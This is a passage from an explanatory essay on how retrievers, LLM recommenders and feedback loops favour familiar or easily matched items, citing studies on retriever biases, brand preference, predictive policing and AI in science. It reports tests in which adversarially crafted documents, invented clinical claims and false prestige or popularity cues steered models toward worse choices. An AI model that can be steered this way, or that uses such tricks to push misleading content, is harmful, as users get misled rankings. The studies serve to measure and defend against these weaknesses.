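The preference in the first contrast may be harmless, because the expected answer is the one in the source data. The second is more worrying, because the largest model preferred the passage about the wrong type of fact almost two-thirds of the time. These percentages probably overstate the problem in everyday use, because the researchers included only cases where the model already favored the expected answer, and the passages were single sentences made from templates.

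The researchers also ran a more natural test with QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have several correct answers. They called a correct answer "known" if the model ranked it among its five most likely completions, and "unknown" if it ranked below twentieth. All the retrievers tended to rank evidence for known answers above evidence for unknown ones. Familiar answers may also have clearer passages about them, which could explain part of the gap. Still, the result suggests a doctor searching for treatments could mostly see evidence for the most familiar one, even when the collection contains good evidence for others.

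### Short, early and literal matches

Simple features of a document's wording and layout can also affect its rank. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, made pairs of documents that differed in one such feature and compared their scores over 250 queries. The retrievers preferred:

- **Short documents.** One sentence about an episode of *The Simpsons* scored higher than a longer text that began with the same sentence.
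- **Early matches.** The same fact earned a lower score when it came later in the document.
- **Literal matches.** For a query about "Seyhun", a text that used this spelling beat an otherwise identical one about "Houshang Seyhoun".
- **Repetition.** Mentioning the name in the query more often raised the score.

These features make a document easier to match but are weak evidence of its worth. A long report that mentions a crucial fact on page 40, under an older spelling of a name, is harder to match than a short press release.

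Fayyaz and colleagues then combined the features and had retrievers choose between two documents. One repeated the name from the query but did not contain the answer, and the other contained the answer in the middle of unrelated text. Even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. A language model given the documents that retrievers preferred did 34% worse than with no documents. The researchers designed the test to exploit these weaknesses, so failures will be less frequent in an ordinary archive. But someone could use the same tricks to push a misleading page up the results.

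At least one of these preferences seems to depend on training. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), one version of the model ModernBERT-base gave the highest scores to evidence at the start of a document, while a version with different training favored evidence near the end. In a third version, position made almost no difference.

### The limit set by embedding dimension

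The number of values in an embedding, its *dimension*, limits which documents a search engine can return together. In two dimensions, for example, four documents might sit at the north, east, south and west points of a circle, with a query pointing in any direction. The two documents nearest the query are always neighbors, such as north and east, so no query can return north and south as the top two, even if someone needs both. With a third dimension, the documents could sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a query could return any pair.

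Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a general version. Suppose a collection has *n* documents, and every possible set of *k* documents must be the top *k* for some query. Suppose also that the documents in the set must outscore all others by at least 2γ, which leaves some room for error. If C(n, k) is the number of possible sets, the dimension *d* must satisfy

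d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof uses the fact that two queries in almost the same position give every document almost the same score. These queries can't return different sets of documents with a clear gap in score between the returned documents and the rest, so each set needs a query at some distance from all the others. Only a limited number of such positions fit into a space of a given dimension.

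For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the minimum embedding dimension is 52 for sets of ten, 425 for sets of 100 and 3,296 for sets of 1,000. Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest that researchers use have about 4,096.

The formula gives a minimum of 4 dimensions to make every pair of 100 documents retrievable, but the actual requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues let a computer place the embeddings freely, without having to represent language, it needed more than 18. However, users never ask for every possible set, and the theorem doesn't identify which sets a given model will fail to return.

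To test whether real models struggle with many combinations, the researchers built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short documents about what people like and 1,000 questions such as "who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into the top 100. BM25 was nearly perfect because the questions and documents used the same words. On a smaller version with 46 documents, replacing those words with synonyms cut BM25's score by more than 89%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, answered every question correctly on the small version without synonyms by reading all 46 documents at once, but no model could read millions of documents for each search.

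The theorem doesn't explain all of these failures. Freely placed embeddings could solve the small version with 12 dimensions, far fewer than the tested models have. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two later studies that found other causes more important on LIMIT, including general failures of learning. It also proves that training a good retriever can be intractable for a broad class of algorithms even when suitable embeddings exist.

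The number of embedding dimensions seems to matter in some practical systems. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026) attributes 40.2% of 500 failed product searches to embeddings with too few dimensions. The easiest tenth of queries gained nothing beyond 32 dimensions, while the hardest tenth needed 256. A company that chose the number of dimensions based on average performance could save storage but make results worse, mainly for difficult searches.

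*Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes a separate problem, in which some ways of calculating similarity leave documents that can never be the nearest match for any query. Suppose three documents have the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 3, and the engine scores each by multiplying it by the query's number. A positive query puts 3 first and a negative one puts 1 first, so 2 never comes first. Nearly all leading retrievers prevent this by scaling all embeddings to the same length, which makes each document the best match for a query at its own position. Users may still never enter such a query.

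### When unequal retrievability is justified

A search engine should return some documents more often than others. A standard reference work answers more questions than a parking notice, so equal exposure would waste readers' time. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) object that a retriever can score worse on the Gini coefficient for ranking documents correctly, because some documents are relevant to more queries than others. Wilkie and Azzopardi discuss the extreme case of a system that returns documents at random, which has a Gini coefficient of 0 but is useless for searching.

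Chang and colleagues group similar queries and calculate inequality within each group. They compared five retrievers on 8.8 million web passages, using about 101,000 real queries in 5,000 groups. nDCG, a measure of ranking quality, runs from 0 to 1 here.

| Retriever | Gini, whole collection | Average Gini within groups | nDCG, first ten results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLADE | 0.395 | 0.306 | 0.446 |
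| TCT-ColBERT | 0.399 | 0.297 | 0.421 |
| BM25, reordered by Mono-T5 | 0.443 | 0.282 | 0.396 |
| BM25, reordered by TCT-ColBERT | 0.447 | 0.283 | 0.371 |
| BM25 | 0.473 | 0.288 | 0.213 |

Over the whole collection, lower inequality goes with better search in every row. Within groups, however, the two best retrievers are the most unequal on average. Five retrievers on one collection are too little evidence to establish a general relationship, but the table shows how much the relationship depends on which documents and queries one compares.

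Older evidence is also mixed. Wilkie and Azzopardi varied the settings of four ranking formulas on five test collections. Inequality and performance were only moderately related under traditional measures of search quality, but performance clearly rose as inequality fell under two measures that account for document length. They attribute the weaker relationship partly to the test collections, in which the documents marked as relevant are unusually long, so a formula that favors long documents scores higher.

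They also describe an experiment that seems to support the objection. Researchers deleted up to 80% of the least retrievable documents under one ranking formula, and 40% to 50% under others, without significantly reducing measured performance. But an engine that almost never returns a document will produce much the same results without it, even if the document is valuable, so the experiment doesn't show that the deleted documents were worthless.

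*Don't Measure Once* (2026) measured how unequally four search engines that write answers with AI cited websites in early 2026. It found an average Gini coefficient of 0.715, ranging from 0.671 for Perplexity to 0.782 for Google's AI Mode. A few sites received most of the citations, but here too the coefficient doesn't measure whether those sites deserved them.

The Gini coefficient does not account for how valuable each document is, so it can show where to look for findability bias but cannot establish it. Counting only relevant documents would help, but the only report of a drug's dangerous side effect would still count no more than a relevant document of little importance.

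## Language models that recommend familiar names

A search engine leaves the reader to choose from its results. When someone asks an assistant such as ChatGPT for "the best" moisturizer or stock, a language model makes the choice, sometimes without searching. The shortlist can then also favor familiar names, because a model most readily produces the names that appeared most often in its training text.

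### How an assistant chooses

When asked for a good face moisturizer in May 2026, ChatGPT named CeraVe as the best overall (Chu and Hou, 2026, *Incumbent Advantage*). Language models learn by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. If many web pages praise the same moisturizer, the model gives that brand a high probability when it answers a question about moisturizers. Most older recommenders instead represent users and items as bare ID numbers and learn from past behavior such as purchases (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026, *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*).

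The number of recommendations is a poor guide to an item's quality when few people have tried it. Suppose 1,000 pages recommend moisturizer A and ten recommend B, which is new. Even if most people who try both prefer B, a model that names brands in proportion to these recommendations will name A 99% of the time.

Familiarity also depends on the language of the question. Chu and Hou asked three commercial models for their top five sunscreen brands. EltaMD appeared in every list when they asked in English, but in no more than 20% of any model's lists when they asked in Chinese. Some of that gap may be sensible if the brand is harder to buy in China.

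Many assistants can also search the web. The model decides whether to search, writes the queries and reads some of the pages the search returns. It then chooses among the names it recalled and those it found. Its answer depends more on recall when it searches less.

AI search systems differ greatly in how many pages they consult. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, ran 4,706 queries through Google's ordinary search and five AI search systems. Perplexity's Sonar consulted an average of 14 pages per query. Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary results, each averaged nine. GPT-4o averaged four pages in a version that always searched, and less than one in a version that could choose whether to search.

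A model can safely skip searching only if it can detect when its memory is out of date. The version of GPT-4o with optional search correctly named the capitals of 249 countries and territories without searching, while the other systems retrieved about four to nine pages per question and did no better. On trending topics, however, it covered only 51% of the relevant concepts, compared with 72% for the version that always searched. Shortly after the boxer Ricky Hatton died, it also reported that he was alive.

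### Known brands against invented ones

Chu and Hou's main experiments tested only the final choice, without a web search. Each list contained ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from brands the researchers had invented. All ten had the same price, rating, number of reviews and active ingredients. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash to recommend one product, in English and in Chinese. The models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials.

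That result is weaker than it sounds, because when ten products are equally good, any tiebreaker a model applies consistently will give one of them every recommendation. A known name is a reasonable tiebreaker, since many people have used the product and the company has a reputation to lose. The buyer loses nothing by following it, but an equally good new brand never gets a chance to prove itself.

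In a second experiment, Chu and Hou tested how much better a single invented brand had to be for the models to choose it over the real one. When the two brands had identical details, the models chose the invented one about 4% to 6% of the time. They chose it 64% of the time when it had the smallest rating advantage tested, and 80% when it had the smallest advantage in number of reviews. Chu and Hou estimate that the models would choose the invented brand half the time if it had a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7.3% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews.

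Switching at that point is reasonable. The products started with 5,000 reviews each. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about one star, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.04 stars between two equally good products. A gap of 0.075 stars is therefore evidence that one product is better, provided the reviews are genuine.

Claude Sonnet recommended the better-rated invented brand much less often than the other two models did. With the smallest rating advantage, the invented brand won only 22% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4o-mini and 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Larger rating advantages raised its share to no more than 42.5%. This preference for known brands looks more like a bias than a consistent use of reputation. A cautious buyer might suspect an unknown company of faking its reviews, but a clinical trial is easier to make up than thousands of reviews,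 and Claude Sonnet chose the invented brand 55% of the time when both products had the same details and the invented brand's description mentioned dermatologists and a peer-reviewed trial. A more boastful version of the claim did reduce the invented brand's share to 9%, a response that resembles suspicion.

Across all three models, the moderate claim raised the invented brand's share from about 4% to 73%, as much as an extra 0.17 stars would have. Sales pressure, such as a warning about limited stock, raised it only to about 12%.

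Chu and Hou then returned to lists of ten, with one real brand and nine invented ones. When one invented brand used the clinical claim, the real brand's share of recommendations fell from 100% to about 20%. When all nine used it, the real brand's share was 94%. In 1,414 trials where only some of the invented brands made the claim, the models never recommended an invented brand that didn't make it. An honest small company could therefore lose recommendations to a famous brand and, if a less honest small competitor makes such a claim, to that competitor as well.

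The basic pattern also appeared with USB-C cables and AA batteries, whose quality is easier to compare. The real brand again won every valid trial in which the products were identical. An invented brand with the smallest rating advantage beat Duracell 67% of the time but Anker only 43%.

Brand explained 1.2% of the variation in the models' rankings, while rating, price and reviews explained 82.4%. Brand's share was small partly because the tested products varied widely in quality, and those with very good or very bad details ranked near the top or bottom whatever their name. Among products of medium quality, real brands had an average rank of 1.5 and invented ones 5.6. Real shortlists often consist of similar products, so brand could matter more there than it did across the whole test.

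A familiar name helps only if it reaches the model, and a retriever can filter it out first. Chu and Hou added a retriever that gave the model only the five descriptions that best matched the query. When no brand used the clinical claim, the real brand was never among the five because its description matched the query poorly, and its share of recommendations fell from 100% to zero. They tested only one simple retriever.

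### False prestige and popularity

In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether signs of prestige could make models overlook a better option. In one task, a model had to pick the best of five research papers. The right choice was an accepted paper with an average review score above 7, and the others scored between 5 and 6. The researchers then added a false cue to one of the weaker papers, such as an affiliation with Google DeepMind or MIT, or a claim that its code had 12,000 stars on the software site GitHub. The table shows how often each model chose the right paper before and after they added the cue.

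| Model | False affiliation | False popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.5% → 60% | 92.5% → 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95% → 57% | 90% → 78% |
| GPT-4o | 94% → 84% | 94% → 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% → 68% | 85% → 69% |

The test makes prestige look like a worse guide than it usually is, because the cue always points to a weaker paper. Outside the test, a good laboratory's name is some evidence of good work, and a reader with no other information should use it. But these models also had the papers' content. Gemini 3 Pro could identify the best paper from content 95% of the time, so its drop to 57% with the cue means it often followed prestige over better evidence.

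The size of the effect depends on how close the options are. When the best candidate in a hiring task met three criteria and the others met two, a false recommendation from a chief executive cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5%. When the others met only one, accuracy stayed at about 99%. GPT-4o was easiest to mislead when a mistake mattered least, and accuracy alone overstates the harm because it counts a slightly worse choice the same as a terrible one.

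Claims that a candidate had a competing job offer did not reduce any model's accuracy. For the cues that did, a warning in the instructions made the loss smaller. With the warning, GPT-4o lost 3.5 points instead of 10 when shown the false affiliation, and 8.5 points instead of 19.5 when shown inflated sales figures in a shopping task. Extra training in reasoning helped less. With a false affiliation, the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model fell from 78% to 51%, and that of a version with reasoning training fell from 77% to 56%.

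### Concentrated investment advice

Models also favor famous companies when they give investment advice. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 16,200 prompts five times each, varying details such as budget and risk tolerance. The models consistently favored certain investments, including shares in Apple and Microsoft. The recommended amounts were highly concentrated, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.94, and instructions meant to reduce the preference did not remove it.

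This is weak evidence of a bias toward familiar names, because Apple and Microsoft are among the most valuable companies in the world. An index fund that holds every company in proportion to its market value also puts far more into them than into small firms. To separate fame from value, researchers would need to compare companies with similar prospects but different amounts of press coverage.

The Gini coefficient is also hard to interpret because the researchers calculated it only over investments that a model mentioned at least once. If a model recommends Apple and Microsoft 50 times each and nothing else, its score is 0. If it also recommends 98 other companies once each, its score rises to 0.49, even though its advice is more varied. In the study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 2,961 different stocks and Gemini 1.5 Flash only 278, but their scores for stocks were similar, at 0.91 and 0.94.

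### Comparison with older recommenders

Language models may favor popular items and still do so less than the systems they replace. Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel (2024), in *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems*, argue that recommending a popular film is fine if the user likes popular films, so they compare recommendations with each person's own viewing history. Their measure is

mean log popularity of the recommended films − mean log popularity of the films watched

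where a film's popularity is the number of ratings it has received. A score of 0 means that the recommendations match the person's usual taste for popular films.

GPT-4 scored 0.39, meaning its recommendations typically had about 1.5 times as many ratings as the films the person had watched. A traditional method that looks for people with similar histories scored 0.63 (about 1.9 times as many), and one that looks for similar films scored 0.96 (about 2.6 times). Of the four language models tested, only GPT-3.5 was more biased than the method based on similar histories. The results clearly favor the language models on popularity bias, although Chu and Hou cite the study for the opposite conclusion.

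GPT-4 recommended films less accurately than a method based on similar people, which had access to everyone's ratings. The researchers withheld some of each person's ratings and checked whether the first five recommendations included one of those films. GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, compared with 31% for the other method. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for niche films, its recommendations became much less popular than the person's usual choices, but its success rate fell to 0.4%. Some of those failures may have been good suggestions, because any film outside the study's catalog of about 10,000 counted as a miss.

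*Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to books and music. The table gives the average number of recorded interactions, such as ratings, for the items each system recommended. Collaborative filters are recommenders that learn from the behavior of many users.

| Recommender | Books | Music | Films |
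|---|---|---|---|
| The most popular items for everyone | 138 | 348 | 182 |
| The most accurate collaborative filter | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| A system that matches genre and, for books, author | 7 | 88 | 24 |

In all three fields, ChatGPT-4 recommended less popular items than the best collaborative filter did. It was more accurate than the filter for books, slightly less accurate for music and much less accurate for films. The systems that matched items by their attributes recommended books and films that were far more obscure, but the one in the table was less accurate than ChatGPT-4 in every field.

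A separate benchmark, *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025), compared the share of less popular items in models' errors with the share in their correct answers, and concluded that language models still have a popularity bias. GPT-4 is several generations old, so newer models may compare differently with the older recommenders.

### The websites AI search cites

AI search also tends to cite less popular websites than ordinary search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources from Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries run in December 2025. The first source came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries in Google Search, 40% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. Kirsten and colleagues similarly found that more than half of the sites AI Overviews consulted were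 missing from Google's first ten results, and 27% were missing from the first 100.

GPT-4o with optional search, which searched the least, was an exception. It rarely cited anything, and when it did, it tended to cite either very popular sites or very obscure ones. Of the sites it cited, 19% were outside the top million, compared with 11% for Google. But among sites within the top million, its median source ranked 1,124th in popularity, compared with 2,352nd for Google and 5,647th for Sonar.

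A system may cite less popular sites because it cannot reach the popular ones, rather than because it is better at finding hidden value. Grossman and colleagues found that Gemini never cited 21 major publishers, including Reuters, Nature and the BBC, all of which block a Google crawler that gathers material for Gemini. Gemini's preference for smaller sites therefore partly reflects which sites it can reach, a form of findability bias that works against famous names. AI Overviews also cited sites less often if they block the crawler, although the block does not prevent AI Overviews from using them.

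The substitutes were not always better. For questions about American politicians, Gemini cited government sites less often than Google Search did and relied more on Fandom, a collection of fan-written wikis, and Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia. Among sources with a credibility rating, 15% of Gemini's were rated medium or low, compared with 10.6% of Google Search's. In another case, an AI Overview named the winner of a boxing match that had not happened yet, apparently because of a joke on a satirical Facebook page.

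AI search may also rely on the same few sources for obscure subjects. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) compared questions about famous and niche brands, and found that AI engines drew on a concentrated, shared set of sources for the niche ones. *User First Intelligence* (2026) reviews an audit in which Wikipedia was the most-cited site across five systems. It also reviews experiments in which AI search favored third-party coverage over companies' own pages. Independent coverage is often more trustworthy, but a new company may not have any.

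### When search agents stop

A *search agent* is a language model that can search repeatedly, open pages and decide when it has enough. This should make it less dependent on familiar names, but only if it examines what it finds. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), agents had to identify particular research papers. With keyword search, they answered 24.6% of 540 questions correctly. In another 51.3%, the agent answered incorrectly without opening the right paper, even though it appeared in the search results. The right paper was missing from the results for only 11.9%.

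In 277 runs, these agents failed without opening the right paper. Of those runs, 110 ended normally, which suggests that agents often settle too early. Another 143 ended because the agent had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, and 24 because it had reached its turn limit. These 167 runs suggest that agents use up their context and turns on the wrong pages, so raising the limits alone might not be enough.

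A better search tool can also shift failures from finding the right paper to later steps. With what the researchers call raw search, the right paper never appeared for 61.7% of questions, and the agent failed to open it for only 12.4%. Keyword search found far more of the papers, but the agents' success rate rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

*ScholarCatalyst* (2026) sets agents the harder task of finding papers that inspired a piece of research. The agents rarely found such papers that a simple retriever had missed, and they dropped many that it had returned. Of the relevant papers in the retriever's top 100, one agent kept 57% among its own top results and another kept 48%. In one example, the retriever ranked two relevant papers first and fifth. Both agents' first searches returned the two papers, but one agent kept only one and the other kept neither. More searching did not help when agents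 narrowed their follow-up searches to a subtopic and missed papers outside it.

Questions in tests of hard-to-find facts, such as OpenAI's BrowseComp, usually have a single short answer. A high score shows that an agent can be persistent, but not that it can find every item in a set. *ScholarQuest* (2026) measures this with questions that have many correct papers. The best agent found an average of 40.5% of the correct papers when a question had 5 to 25 of them, but only 27.8% when it had 151 to 200. Some decline is natural under a limited budget, and the share of papers found doesn't show whether the missing ones were the most valuable.

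More recent agents still have trouble finding every item in a set. *MExAS* (2026), a benchmark, tested three frontier agents that used OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, which let models work with files and tools. The Codex agents often missed part of the set, and Claude Code could be much less efficient than a simple program that searched everything.

To fix these faults, the Codex agents needed to search further, while Claude Code needed a more efficient way to cover the collection. *DeepSearchQA* (2026) argues that agents need a stopping rule based on whether the set is probably complete and whether more searching would be productive. A shopper who wants only one decent moisturizer doesn't need such a rule and can stop at the first good one.

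## How past finds steer later searches

Many recommenders learn from the results of their earlier recommendations. An inspector's verdict, an arrest or a click becomes training data for the next shortlist, so past finds influence where people look next.

### What the records leave out

When a judge refuses bail, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses this example to explain selective labels. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid.

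Suppose a tax office has 1,000 returns, of which 135 are fraudulent. Inspectors have checked 200 and confirmed 90 frauds, all with missing receipts and each worth $1,000. The other 45 frauds run through subsidiaries, are worth $20,000 each and are among the 800 returns nobody has opened. A model trained on the checked returns learns that missing receipts indicate fraud. If the office tests the model on some of the 200 checked returns, it catches every fraud. Across all 1,000 returns, it catches 90 of the 135 frauds, which account for only 9% of the money. The test doesn't reveal this gap because the same inspectors chose the returns for both training and testing. If the office counts unopened returns as honest, the model may even learn that subsidiaries are a sign of honesty.

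Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could measure this problem because they had data on loans that a lender had approved at random. A lender's ordinary records make a model look better than it is, since they cover only the applicants an earlier model rated as safest. Estimating the missing outcomes of rejected applicants improved predictions only modestly. Correcting the evaluation helped more, raising profit by about 8% when the researchers used the corrected evaluation to decide what share of applicants to accept.

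The records may also omit the reason for a check. If an inspector checks a return because the taxpayer sounded nervous on the phone, the checked returns differ from the others in a way that the model's data doesn't include. Medical records have a similar gap when a doctor orders a test because of a suspicion that isn't recorded.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in how lenient decision-makers are. Suppose a court assigns cases at random, and the most lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 70. The model picks 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain, which leaves 70 people whose behavior is on record. If fewer of those 70 commit crimes than of the 70 the stricter judge released, the model chose better than that judge. The method can't test how the model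 would treat the ten people the lenient judge detained, and it would not help the tax office if no inspector had ever opened a return with subsidiaries.

Researchers have since developed more rigorous methods. But the data for judging a new system still come from the decision process the system is meant to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

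### The urn model

Selective labels do more damage when they also determine the next round of checks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, model this with an urn that contains balls of two colors, one for each of two districts. Each ball represents a recorded crime. Every day the model does the following:

1. Draw a ball at random, note its color and put it back. A police officer patrols that district.
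2. The officer finds a crime with probability λ_A in district A, or λ_B in district B.
3. If the officer finds one, add another ball of the same color.

With n_A and n_B balls in the urn, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from district A is

(n_A × λ_A) / (n_A × λ_A + n_B × λ_B)

District A's true share of the crime is λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B). The two agree only when the urn has equal numbers of each color.

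If crime is equally common in both districts, the records never show this. The long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of balls. If each district starts with one ball, every split of patrols is equally likely. If A starts with three and B with one, A has an 87.5% chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

The table shows the average outcome when the rates differ. Each round has 100 patrols, which find a crime 20% of the time in North and 30% of the time in South. Both districts start with 50 records.

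| Round | Patrols, North / South | Crimes found | Records afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 / 50 | 10 / 15 | 60 / 65 |
| 2 | 48 / 52 | 9.6 / 15.6 | 69.6 / 80.6 |
| 3 | 46.3 / 53.7 | 9.3 / 16.1 | 78.9 / 96.7 |
| 9 | 40 / 60 | 8 / 18 | 129.6 / 200.6 |

Ensign and colleagues want patrols in proportion to crime, so South should get 60% of them. South reaches that share in round 9, but its share keeps growing. By round 100, North gets less than a quarter of the patrols, and North's share eventually approaches zero. South's records grow faster because it has more crime and because more officers are there to find it.

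Even a small difference has this effect in the long run. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the patrols end up entirely in the second district with probability 1. But if the districts start with equal records, then by the same kind of average calculation, the first district's records would have to grow about 3.5 billionfold before the second got 90% of the patrols. In practice, when the rates are similar, the starting records matter much more than the difference in rates. The drift can be faster if the system discards old records, as in the researchers' simulations, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round.

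A police force that only wanted to find as many crimes as possible would be right to send every patrol to South, because in this model finding crimes doesn't leave fewer to find. The bias appears when crimes are harder to find in one district than the other. Suppose North has twice as much crime as South, but most of North's crime happens indoors, so patrols still find crime 20% of the time in North and 30% in South. The table stays the same, and patrols still shift toward South even though it has less crime.

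Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some records. When an officer finds a crime, the system keeps the record with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. Suppose North gets 20 patrols and finds four crimes, while South gets 80 and finds 24. The system keeps 80% of North's records and 20% of South's, or 3.2 and 4.8 on average, which restores the ratio of 2 to 3 but discards an average of 20 of the 28 records. Giving more weight to records from rarely patrolled districts would also correct the ratio, without discarding any. Neither method helps with the indoor crime, because the records would still settle at 2 to 3 when the true ratio is 2 to 1.

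### Drug policing in Oakland

An early demonstration of the loop used police records from Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve?*, Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) compared drug arrests in 2010 with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey and a simulated population. Neighborhoods around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, but estimated drug use varied much less between neighborhoods.

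Lum and Isaac then gave the police records to an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes, and they ran it for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged places that the arrest records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. The algorithm used no data on race, but the locations were enough to produce the disparity.

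To test for feedback, a simulation of predictive policing assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and added these to the next day's data. The algorithm's crime forecasts for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

Ensign and colleagues used the same data in their own simulations. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and one chosen at random had seven. The first area had 87 times as many records but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use. When the urn model learned only from crimes that officers found, it sent all the patrols to the first area, though a share proportional to estimated drug use would have been 61%. They also ran PredPol's algorithm for 300 simulated years. Its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right ratio. With the correction, the predictions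 were still noisy but fluctuated around that ratio.

These studies show how the algorithm responds to biased records, but they did not observe the loop in a working police department. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not have PredPol's actual predictions. The 20% increase was an assumption, and their estimates of drug use could be wrong because they placed drug use where people live. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a nonprofit, replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the feedback result doesn't depend on those estimates, because even representative data will become unrepresentative if police find extra crime where the algorithm sends them.

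### Popularity loops

News sites and online shops can have the same loop, with clicks in place of arrests. Suppose a site has two articles, and 10% of the people who see each one click on it. If the site shows the first to 5,000 readers and the second to 500, the first gets 500 clicks and the second gets 50. A system that ranks articles by total clicks will put the first one on top again, even though readers like both equally.

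Dividing clicks by views solves that problem, but an article with few views can still score low by chance. If only 20 people see it, there is a 12% chance that none of them clicks. A system that then stops showing the article will never collect the evidence that would correct the mistake.

Some popular items deserve their position, and a feedback loop can bring a good item to more people. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* identifies the difficulty as telling whether an item became popular because of its quality or because the system promoted it.

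*Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) describes an experiment in which some readers of a news site got personalized recommendations instead of the existing ones, which gave considerable weight to popularity. All three measures of popularity bias were lower for these readers, and the decrease was significant in the daily measurements. Their clicks also covered more of the site's articles on an average day. The bias was strongest among the least active readers, about whom a personalized system has the least information. The experiment shows that changing the ranking can weaken the loop in the short term, but these measures don't show whether the less popular articles were more useful to readers.

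Feedback may also have affected Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu outbreaks from people's searches. It consistently predicted too many cases from 2011 to 2014. Lum and Isaac report that many people attribute the error to Google's recommendation system, which had begun suggesting flu-related searches to people who did not have flu.

### AI tools and the choice of research topics

Past discoveries leave data behind, and AI tools work best where data are plentiful. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) covers 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods, from early machine learning to chatbots, and it found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

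Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Much of this gap may reflect which scientists adopt AI, and a scientist who writes more papers has more chances to write one that uses it. For a fairer comparison, Hao and colleagues matched scientists who adopted AI in their third year with others who had similar early careers but never adopted it. By the tenth year, the adopters received 24% more citations a year and published about 10% more papers.

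To compare the range of topics, the researchers turned each paper into an embedding with 768 dimensions. In each field they repeatedly drew 1,000 papers that used AI and 1,000 that didn't. For each sample they found the average position, **c**, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper:

knowledge extent = max ‖**p**_i − **c**‖

where **p**_i is the position of paper *i*. The median was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers. AI papers covered less ground in all six sciences, and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A separate measure, which doesn't depend on the single farthest paper, also found them more concentrated. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as a sign of overlapping work by people unaware of one another.

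The 4.63% is a difference between two groups of papers, so it doesn't mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount. Some of the difference might come from the embeddings, since papers that use similar methods tend to use similar words even when their subjects differ.

Hao and colleagues looked for reasons why some topics attract more AI than others. Earlier citations and funding priorities had almost no correlation with AI use, but the abundance of data had a correlation of 0.24 for papers published before 2015, 0.36 for those from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 for later ones. However, they measured abundance by how often a topic's papers contained words such as "data" and "dataset", which AI papers are likely to use anyway. The narrowing also persisted among topics with similar amounts of data, so abundance can't be the whole explanation. They acknowledge that they cannot fully establish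 cause and effect.

Narrower research reflects findability bias only if the neglected topics, allowing for how hard they are to study, were worth more than the extra work on popular ones. Hao and colleagues worry about questions with little data, such as the origins of natural phenomena. But across 252 subfields, they found almost no correlation between the range of topics and either citations or a measure of how far papers break with earlier work, so their data don't show that subfields with a wider range do better.

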